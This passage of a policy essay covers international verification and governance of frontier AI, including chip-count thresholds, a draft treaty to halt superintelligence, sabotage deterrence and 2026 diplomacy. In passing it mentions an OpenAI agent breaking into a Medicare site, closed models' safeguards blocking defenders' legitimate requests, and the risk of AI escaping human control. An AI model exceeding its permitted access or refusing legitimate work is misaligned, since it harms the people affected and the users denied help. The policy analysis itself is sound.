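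Scher and Thiergart also describe a simple way to allow inference while preventing large training runs. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run a trained model to answer written questions, but data would move between groups too slowly to train a large model efficiently across them. Inspectors would check the cables and cameras without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with existing technology in under a year, but warn that better methods of training across distant sites could defeat it.

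However, giving inspectors access again raises the trade-off between transparency and security. Code and weights may be among a government's most sensitive secrets, and an inspector who reads them could take home exactly what a rival wants. Counting chips reveals fairly little compared with reading the code that runs on them, which reveals nearly everything. The technical methods are attractive mainly because they might replace the inspector who reads the code with a machine that outputs yes or no.

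Baker and colleagues note that a state may trust a third-party inspector more than a rival not to steal secrets or damage equipment. But a third party would take longer to set up and would lack a great power's intelligence resources. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

Research continues with little funding. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for sealed devices that monitor chips, with between $2 million and $10 million expected for related work in 2025. That money would buy a few hundred H100 AI chips. Papers published in 2026 are still mostly about what could be built. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for instance, classifies the technical methods for verifying and enforcing an agreement but sets aside the legal, commercial and political obstacles to using them.

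### A limit on computing power

Many proposals would limit the number of operations a developer may use to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* calls the underlying idea a *compute threshold*, an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, so inspectors must account for everything above it.

An illustrative limit on training an AI model is 10^24 operations. An H100 chip might do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in real training, so a state with 1,000 hidden chips could break the limit in about 29 days. A small group with 16 chips would need about five years and would probably give up.

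This gap would let inspectors concentrate on the larger collections and leave small users alone, but even a collection large enough to matter can be a tiny share of all chips. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024. If inspectors accounted for 99.9 percent of two million chips, the remaining 2,000 could reach the limit in about two weeks. A small percentage error therefore leaves room for serious cheating, as it does with stockpiles of bomb material.

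Measurement errors in lawful data centres cause the same problem. If a site has 20,000 chips and sensors measure their work to within 5 percent, the margin of error equals the work of 1,000 chips. A secret training run at the limit could fit within that margin every month.

Scher and Thiergart think verification should aim to make a forbidden run take more than a hundred times as long. If a state could otherwise use 1,000 chips, inspectors would have to leave it with fewer than ten unwatched. Ten chips would take nearly eight years to reach 10^24 operations. The groups of 128 chips with slow outside connections would exceed the ten-chip limit, and one group alone could reach 10^24 operations in about 226 days.

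A higher limit would be much easier to check. Two thousand chips running for two months do about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the projects Baker and colleagues have in mind are at least four times as large. They suggest that governments might watch only clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, since frontier developers were already close to that scale in 2025. Inspectors would then have far fewer places to visit, but states could lawfully train much more powerful models.

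### When algorithms improve

A fixed limit also weakens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of operations needed falls to a third each year. The table shows what it would take to train a model as capable as one that needed 10^24 operations when states signed the agreement.

| Years after signing | Operations needed | Time with 1,000 chips | Time with 16 chips | Chips needed to finish in a year |
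|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 29 days | 5 years | 79 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10 days | 20 months | 26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3 days | 7 months | 9 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 1 day | 2 months | 3 |

After three years, 16 chips could do in two months what would have taken them five years at the start. The calculation leaves out improvements in the chips, which would shorten these times further. A developer that obeyed the limit could also train a model that would have needed 27 times as many operations three years earlier. The agreement would then no longer prevent what it was meant to prevent, even if nobody had broken it.

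States could lower the limit each year, but inspectors would then have to watch smaller and smaller users. By Baker and colleagues' figures, 100 high-end gaming cards have about the computing power of 33 H100s, so the nine chips in the third row are equivalent to about 27 gaming cards. To check that nobody in a country has put 27 gaming cards together, inspectors would have to watch a great many homes and small businesses, which begins to resemble the surveillance of everyone that Bostrom describes.

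Baker and colleagues conclude that an agreement probably cannot keep a given capability out of reach permanently. They would use the agreement to monitor the newest systems, so that governments have time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread. This seems the most realistic purpose for a limit on computing power. It also suggests that an agreement should include a procedure for revising the limit, since the number in the treaty could be out of date before every state had ratified it.

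*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds a related problem with a complete pause. In its economic model, one country leads and another follows, and either can agree to pause but still advance in secret. The agreement can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither country more than it gains from cooperating. But even if both comply, the supply of computing power grows during the pause. Each year, a secret project would therefore need less time to catch up with the frozen frontier (the "breakout time", in nuclear terms), and the other country would have less time to respond. In Gan's simulations, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months. The exact figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism is convincing.

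One response is to limit research as well as computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on a draft treaty about superintelligent AI, considers how inspectors could verify such limits in signatory countries. Few people can advance the frontier at present, and they need chips to test their ideas, so inspectors could monitor both the people and their experiments. But automation would reduce the need for human experts, and an idea leaves much less evidence than a data centre. A state that let foreigners monitor its best scientists would also give up a great deal of secrecy and freedom.

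### Missiles, warheads and germs

AI resembles a different weapon at each stage of its development.

| | What outsiders can see | How easily a cheat can make more | What inspectors might learn by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | Silos, submarines and flight tests | Each one needs a factory | Fairly little |
| Warheads | Almost nothing | Each one needs scarce material | The design |
| Germs | Buildings, but not what is growing inside | They multiply | Valuable strains and methods |
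| AI before training | Chip factories and large data centres | Each chip needs a very advanced factory | Fairly little from counting chips |
| AI after training | Very little | Anyone who has the weights can copy them | The weights and code |

Before training, AI is about as open to inspection as uranium or missiles. The chips are scarce and hard to make, and inspectors can count them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a comparison with chemical weapons, for which inspectors monitor the ingredients of poison gas as well as the gas. It also compares cloud companies to banks, because both stand between a customer and a regulated activity, but notes that the comparison fails for developers who own their chips.

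In one respect, chips give inspectors less evidence of forbidden work than uranium does. A uranium plant must process its product much further before it can be used in a bomb, and inspectors can measure how far the processing has gone. Chips can switch from lawful to forbidden work as soon as someone loads a new program. The consultants of 1946 had the same objection to inspecting lawful atomic plants. A complete register of chips would help, because any large group of unregistered chips would be a violation regardless of what it was computing.

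After training, an AI system is more like a pathogen, because a government that has hidden one copy of the weights can make as many more as it likes. Watching it delete the other copies would not prove that it had given up the system. Running the copies still takes chips, and serving millions of users takes a lot of them, so a large deployment would be easier to detect than a stored vial of a pathogen, but a few copies working on a narrow task would not be.

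The best time to inspect is before and during training. An agency that began work after several countries had trained a dangerous model could still count their chips, but it would have no reliable way to find every copy of the model.

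## Artificial intelligence: proposals for a global institution, and the alternatives

No international body inspects AI chips or training runs. In autumn 2026, several groups of governments proposed steps towards one, while the United States told the United Nations that it would oppose any global regulator. The proposals range from a body that writes standards to one that could forbid large-scale AI training anywhere in the world.

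### Setting standards and calling meetings

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission endorsed the Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The leaders want companies to test their models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

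The proposal commits nobody to much. "Enabling" verification could mean anything from approving inspection methods to sending inspectors. A power to convene states is useful only if somebody notices that a system has crossed a threshold, and outsiders can seldom tell how capable an unreleased model is. A body that relied on developers' reports would not have told Australia's prime minister, one of the signatories, about the Medicare break-in any sooner than OpenAI did.

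The call invites states that stay out to sign later, but puts no other pressure on them. Neither the United States nor China signed it. Some global bodies are useful even before the main powers have fully joined. The test-ban organisation in Vienna, for example, can record tremors from countries that never ratified its treaty, because tremors cross borders. Training a model sends no comparable signal abroad, so a standards body without the United States and China would rely mostly on what their companies chose to disclose.

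### An agency like the IAEA

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI argued that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need a body like the IAEA to inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers used their models. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said the same year that he favoured the idea.

Members of a global AI agency would declare their chips and large training runs, and inspectors would check the declarations. Because the inspectors would come from many countries, governments might believe findings they would not accept from the United States or China alone.

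The IAEA is an awkward model for an AI agency because it mostly inspects countries that have given up nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers need not accept its safeguards. An AI agency that worked the same way would mostly inspect countries with little frontier AI. To be useful, it would have to work mainly in the United States and China, and both would have to give it closer access to their most valuable technology than any nuclear power has given the IAEA to its warheads. If the agency caught either country cheating, that country could veto any response by the Security Council.

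Countries accepted the IAEA's inspectors partly because the same bargain protected their right to nuclear power. The closest equivalent for AI is probably access to computing power. At a UN summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026, participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic supply, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). These pools might persuade many countries to join a global AI institution, but not the United States and China, whose membership matters most, because they already have plenty of chips.

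The IAEA could not make India, Israel or Pakistan join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that sell nuclear equipment partly filled the gap by restricting exports. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes similar restrictions, along with an agency that would certify each country's system of regulation instead of inspecting companies itself. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries or to buy goods made with those countries' AI. A country that needs the members' chips and customers would then have a reason to join. This pressure would work well on a small country but much less well on China, which has a huge market and makes some of its own chips.

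### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the American Machine Intelligence Research Institute, provide a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think developers are not on track to control such a system, and that it could plausibly cause human extinction. Their treaty would stop anyone from building it until researchers had worked out how to control it, which might take decades.

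The main limits concern the number of operations used in training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No reporting or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | The developer submits its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs the consent of American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

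Developers had already passed the upper limit when Scher and colleagues proposed it. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Under the proposal, people could keep using such models but not substantially retrain them.

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size would need two years to reach the upper limit. The earlier estimate of five years assumed slower calculations. Owners would keep their chips but need permission to move them, and inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

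Any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its stated purpose. A large undeclared cluster would be a violation in itself. Both rules treat unauthorised activity as a danger signal, as the 1946 plan for atomic energy did, but without that plan's international ownership.

The treaty would also ban research that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues regret the ban but consider it unavoidable, because better methods would steadily weaken any fixed limit on computing power. Some advances also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

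### Two vetoes

An Executive Council would run the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, which could admit others. The council would act only by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, but either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

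Any party could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, but the inspection would need the consent of both council members, China and the United States. Each could therefore block inspections on its own territory. On paper, this makes the draft much weaker for the two countries most able to build superintelligence than the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty from the 1990s under which no single member can block an inspection.

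Scher and colleagues rely on other protections. American and Chinese inspectors would already be inside the declared facilities. Each government would keep its own spies and satellites, and the technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned. If one government blocked an inspection without good reason, the other could treat the refusal as evidence and prepare to leave the agreement. Between these two countries, the agreement would work much like the old missile treaties.

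Countries such as Norway and Kenya would have no vote on the treaty's council unless the two founders let them in. Either an American or a Chinese inspector could block a medium-sized training run in Oslo, and either government could keep the limits in place indefinitely by refusing to raise them. Scher and colleagues accept that somebody could abuse the powers they propose, but argue that the present course is worse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close. If it is far away or impossible, the treaty would give two governments lasting control over other countries' technology for little benefit, and carry some of the danger of tyranny that worries Bostrom's critics.

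### What happens to a country that refuses

Scher and colleagues think a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only those two countries paused, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. If they are right, anyone left out can cause the harm, which is the premise that the five-step argument for global institutions lacked.

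Their treaty would put pressure on outsiders. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to outsiders. They would need the technical body's permission to sell outsiders other advanced chips. The draft's definition of "advanced" includes chips made with methods dating back to about 2011, so this could affect makers of phones and cars. Members could also spy on outsiders, impose sanctions on them, and stop them from renting chips over the internet. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could take further steps to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built by an outsider as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

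All this follows from their view of the risk. But the strikes on Iran show that a forceful response can leave much unsettled, and a nuclear-armed state that refused to join would be far harder to coerce than Iran.

Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips but few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA, which inspects its nuclear plants under an agreement that includes the United States. Members that left would also be a problem, because their chips would still be on their own soil, as the atomic plants proposed in 1946 would have been, and they might need little time to start a forbidden project. Destroying all AI chips could extend that time to a decade or more, but the world would lose the useful work the chips do.

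Scher and colleagues say that no government is ready to sign such a treaty, and they suggest starting with smaller steps that build confidence. Their draft is therefore best read as a description of what stopping superintelligence would require if they are right about the danger.

### The American case for national laws

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, rejected "a globalist scheme of control", MeriTalk reported. He supported international discussion but said a global regulator would not make the world prosperous. In his view, Americans' elected representatives should regulate for Americans, and other governments should do the same for their own people.

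There is a good case for regulating AI through national law. A national regulator can demand documents, fine a company or switch off a data centre without asking a foreign government. Since a few companies in two countries do most of the frontier work, two sets of national laws could cover most of it. Legislatures can also correct a mistake faster than 190 states can amend a treaty, and voters can remove the legislators who made it. The European Union passed its AI Act without a global agreement, and the act applies to foreign companies that sell there.

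But the argument depends on governments regulating, and the American government was reluctant. Kratsios pointed to testing with AI companies and to existing law enforcement powers. Trump wrote the next day, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). He had told the General Assembly that whichever country won the race in superintelligence would win overall. A government that believes this will think strict rules at home help its rival, much like a state in the second game described earlier, which gains more from building alone than from mutual restraint.

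National laws also protect foreigners only incidentally. Australia had the right to regulate its own hospitals and websites, but not to inspect the American company whose agent broke into one of them. A government has little reason to act quickly when its own citizens are not harmed.

### What China asks for

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, supports talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, and says that AI should always remain under human control. It says that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and it opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of technology. President Xi Jinping repeated the point about human control at the White House on 24 September 2026. Trump had claimed that morning that China, like the United States, wanted to leave AI as it was.

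In July 2026 China launched its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that governments should not use safety as an excuse to deny others technology.

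The position may be partly sincere, but it also suits China. An institution in which developing countries had many votes would probably object to American controls on chip exports, and Xi wanted Washington to loosen those controls. Neither the 2023 document nor Xi's remark commits China to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

### Keeping a lead

Some people would rather rely on one country's lead in AI than on promises. They argue that if the United States is far enough ahead, it has time to be careful. A developer with a 12-month lead could spend ten months on testing and still finish first, whereas one with a lead of a few weeks would have to choose between testing thoroughly and finishing first.

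This strategy looks feasible because few companies supply advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors. A few friendly governments can therefore slow a rival down without its consent.

In June 2026 the US government also restricted the models themselves, barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful system, according to Newsday (2026). Anthropic had described its models as highly capable of finding weaknesses in software, so keeping the system from foreigners could give defenders time to fix them. But the ban also covered allies. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, sought a way to share such models with "trusted partners"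 at a summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies. Sources described the idea to The National (2026) as a way to stay ahead of China.

This strategy depends heavily on the size of the lead. Trump says the United States is ahead "by a lot", while Scher and colleagues put the lead at around six months in 2025. A rival that stole a finished model could eliminate the lead in models immediately, so the strategy needs very good security as well as export controls. It also needs the leader to use the extra time for safety work, but a government that talks mainly about winning may use it to get further ahead.

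Controls can hurt defenders as well. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when his company tried to use closed American models against the July attack, their safeguards blocked the requests. His team then used an open Chinese model.

### Two governments, or twenty

A deal between the United States and China would involve the fewest parties and cover the most capability. The missile treaties show that two rivals can agree on detailed inspections without trusting each other or involving other countries. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, a joint pause would last about four times as long as an American one before anyone else caught up, and the two governments could probably extend it by restricting access to chips.

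Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Security Council that governments could start small, with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by ways for states to verify each other's commitments, and then a global system of alerts. The United States and China could begin the first two steps between themselves. Other countries would have no part in such a deal, but they would still be safer than during an AI race.

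The obstacle is that both governments may prefer to race. A coalition of other countries could at least begin without them. In November 2025 the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and several research institutes published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which the Paris Peace Forum (2025) summarised as a plan to pool computing equipment, data and talent. Countries too small to build frontier AI alone could then depend less on American or Chinese companies. But they would also add another developer to the race, which Scher and colleagues would consider a mistake.

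A coalition can also use access to its customers as leverage. In a message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept common safety principles to get access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. A developer that expected $4 billion in profit from the coalition's countries would comply with rules that cost it $1 billion, but it would leave if the coalition was so small that the profit was only $500 million. Developers would find it hard to leave a coalition that included the whole European Union, Japan and Canada.

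Some coalition members have leverage beyond access to their customers. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, signed both the September call and a later one in Paris, and in principle it could make sales of chip-making machines depend on safety rules. This power may be hard to use in practice, because it would put pressure on the United States, on which the Netherlands relies for defence. A coalition would also have trouble with models that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI used the agent that reached the Medicare site, because the company can give such a model access to the internet without releasing it in any foreign market.

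### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a kind of deterrence that needs no treaty. Hendrycks runs the American research group Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to head Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state would see a rival's bid for dominance through AI as a threat to its survival, and would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The sabotage could escalate from covert cyberattacks on training runs to missile strikes on data centres. Since every leading state would expect this, none would make the attempt. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

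The idea is attractive because nobody has to trust an inspector or sign anything, and a country with no frontier AI could take part if its hackers were good enough. The largest data centres are easy to find and depend on power lines and cooling equipment that are easy to damage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this balance already exists. They propose making it more stable by having states announce in advance what would provoke them to attack, and by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

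The threat of sabotage would be a much weaker deterrent than nuclear retaliation. If a rival had a 60 percent chance of noticing a secret project in time and sabotage had a 50 percent chance of stopping it, the project would be stopped only 30 percent of the time. A state whose project was sabotaged would also lose only a data centre and could try again, whereas a state that starts a nuclear war expects to lose its cities. A government that expected a decisive advantage from success might accept that risk.

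Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney similarly objected in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states see little of each other's progress and cannot be sure that an attack would achieve much. The point at which a project becomes intolerable is also vague, unlike a missile launch. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, worried that attacks on data centres could escalate into a wider war. False alarms would be dangerous too, since outsiders can't easily tell what a data centre is doing.

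A treaty could reduce some of these problems. Inspectors would make false alarms less likely, and if all large clusters had to be at declared sites, governments would know what to disable when a member cheated. Scher and colleagues mention this as an advantage of their draft. Their treaty and the deterrence strategy both rely on force against a determined violator, but under the treaty states could first check the facts.

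### The state of the talks in November 2026

Whatever they said in public, the United States and China started talking. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. By early October the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) described a narrow deal between them on AI incidents. Such a deal can only help each government learn what the other already knows. The two governments also agreed to further talks, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

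On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris call. Its text, available in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. The companies promised mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. All the signatories agreed to work on common evaluation methods and faster warnings about incidents. They agreed only to explore whether they needed a new mechanism for cooperation.

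OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI were among the first signatories of the Paris Call, but Google, Meta and Chinese companies were not. Britain, Canada, France and Japan also signed, but the United States and China did not. Macron said that 18 leaders of countries and 11 leaders of AI companies had signed by 23 November. Libnanews (2026) noted that the Élysée's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call has no means of enforcement. The complaint is accurate, though a text with penalties would probably have had fewer signatures.

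At the end of the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, Guterres asked UN members to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted countries to use comparable assessments and learn from each other's incidents, but did not assume that one model would suit them all, WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported. None of these proposals requires inspectors. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the work will fall to his successor.

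A General Assembly meeting on AI is due on 15 December. The United States will host the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, in Miami the same month. *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington has asked the other members not to create new institutions to govern AI, and that Canada has signalled it will oppose this. The G20 cannot compel anyone, but national governments often cite its wording later. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and plans to put AI near the top of the agenda.

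### Disputes about facts and disputes about power

Some of these disagreements are factual, and evidence could change people's minds about them, but the disagreements over who gets to decide would remain even if everyone agreed on the danger.

| Dispute | Mainly about | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Will advanced AI escape human control, and how soon? | Facts | Research, tests and incidents |
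| Can inspectors enforce a limit on computing power? | Facts | Trials in working data centres |
| How far ahead is the United States? | Facts | Better intelligence and shared tests |
| Who may buy advanced chips? | Both | Evidence of misuse, then a bargain |
| May companies publish a model's weights? | Both | Evidence of harm, then a bargain |
| Who has a vote or a veto? | Power | A bargain |

People disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Trump mocks warnings that it could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Someone who thinks the chance is close to zero has no reason to accept foreign inspectors, let alone a ban that might last for decades.

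Scher and colleagues seem too hopeful in expecting that world leaders would find the political will for a treaty if they understood the danger. In 1946 nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do to a city, and the United States and the Soviet Union still failed to agree on who would give up what, and in which order. Much of the argument in 2026 is also about power and access, and new evidence about the risk would not settle it. Kratsios spoke about sovereignty, Pakistan about access to technology, and Delangue about a few companies controlling everything. Guterres called AI the biggest transfer of power in human history, from states to a small number of companies and people.

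It could still make a bargain easier. Governments accept an unfair arrangement more readily when the alternative frightens them, as most countries did when they let five states keep their nuclear weapons. Governments also need a way to agree on the facts, which helps to explain why incident reporting has got further than any other proposal. The September call, Amodei, Altman, Bessent, the Paris signatories and Guterres all support some version of it. A government that reports an incident gives up very little power and doesn't have to accept anyone else's view of how dangerous AI is.
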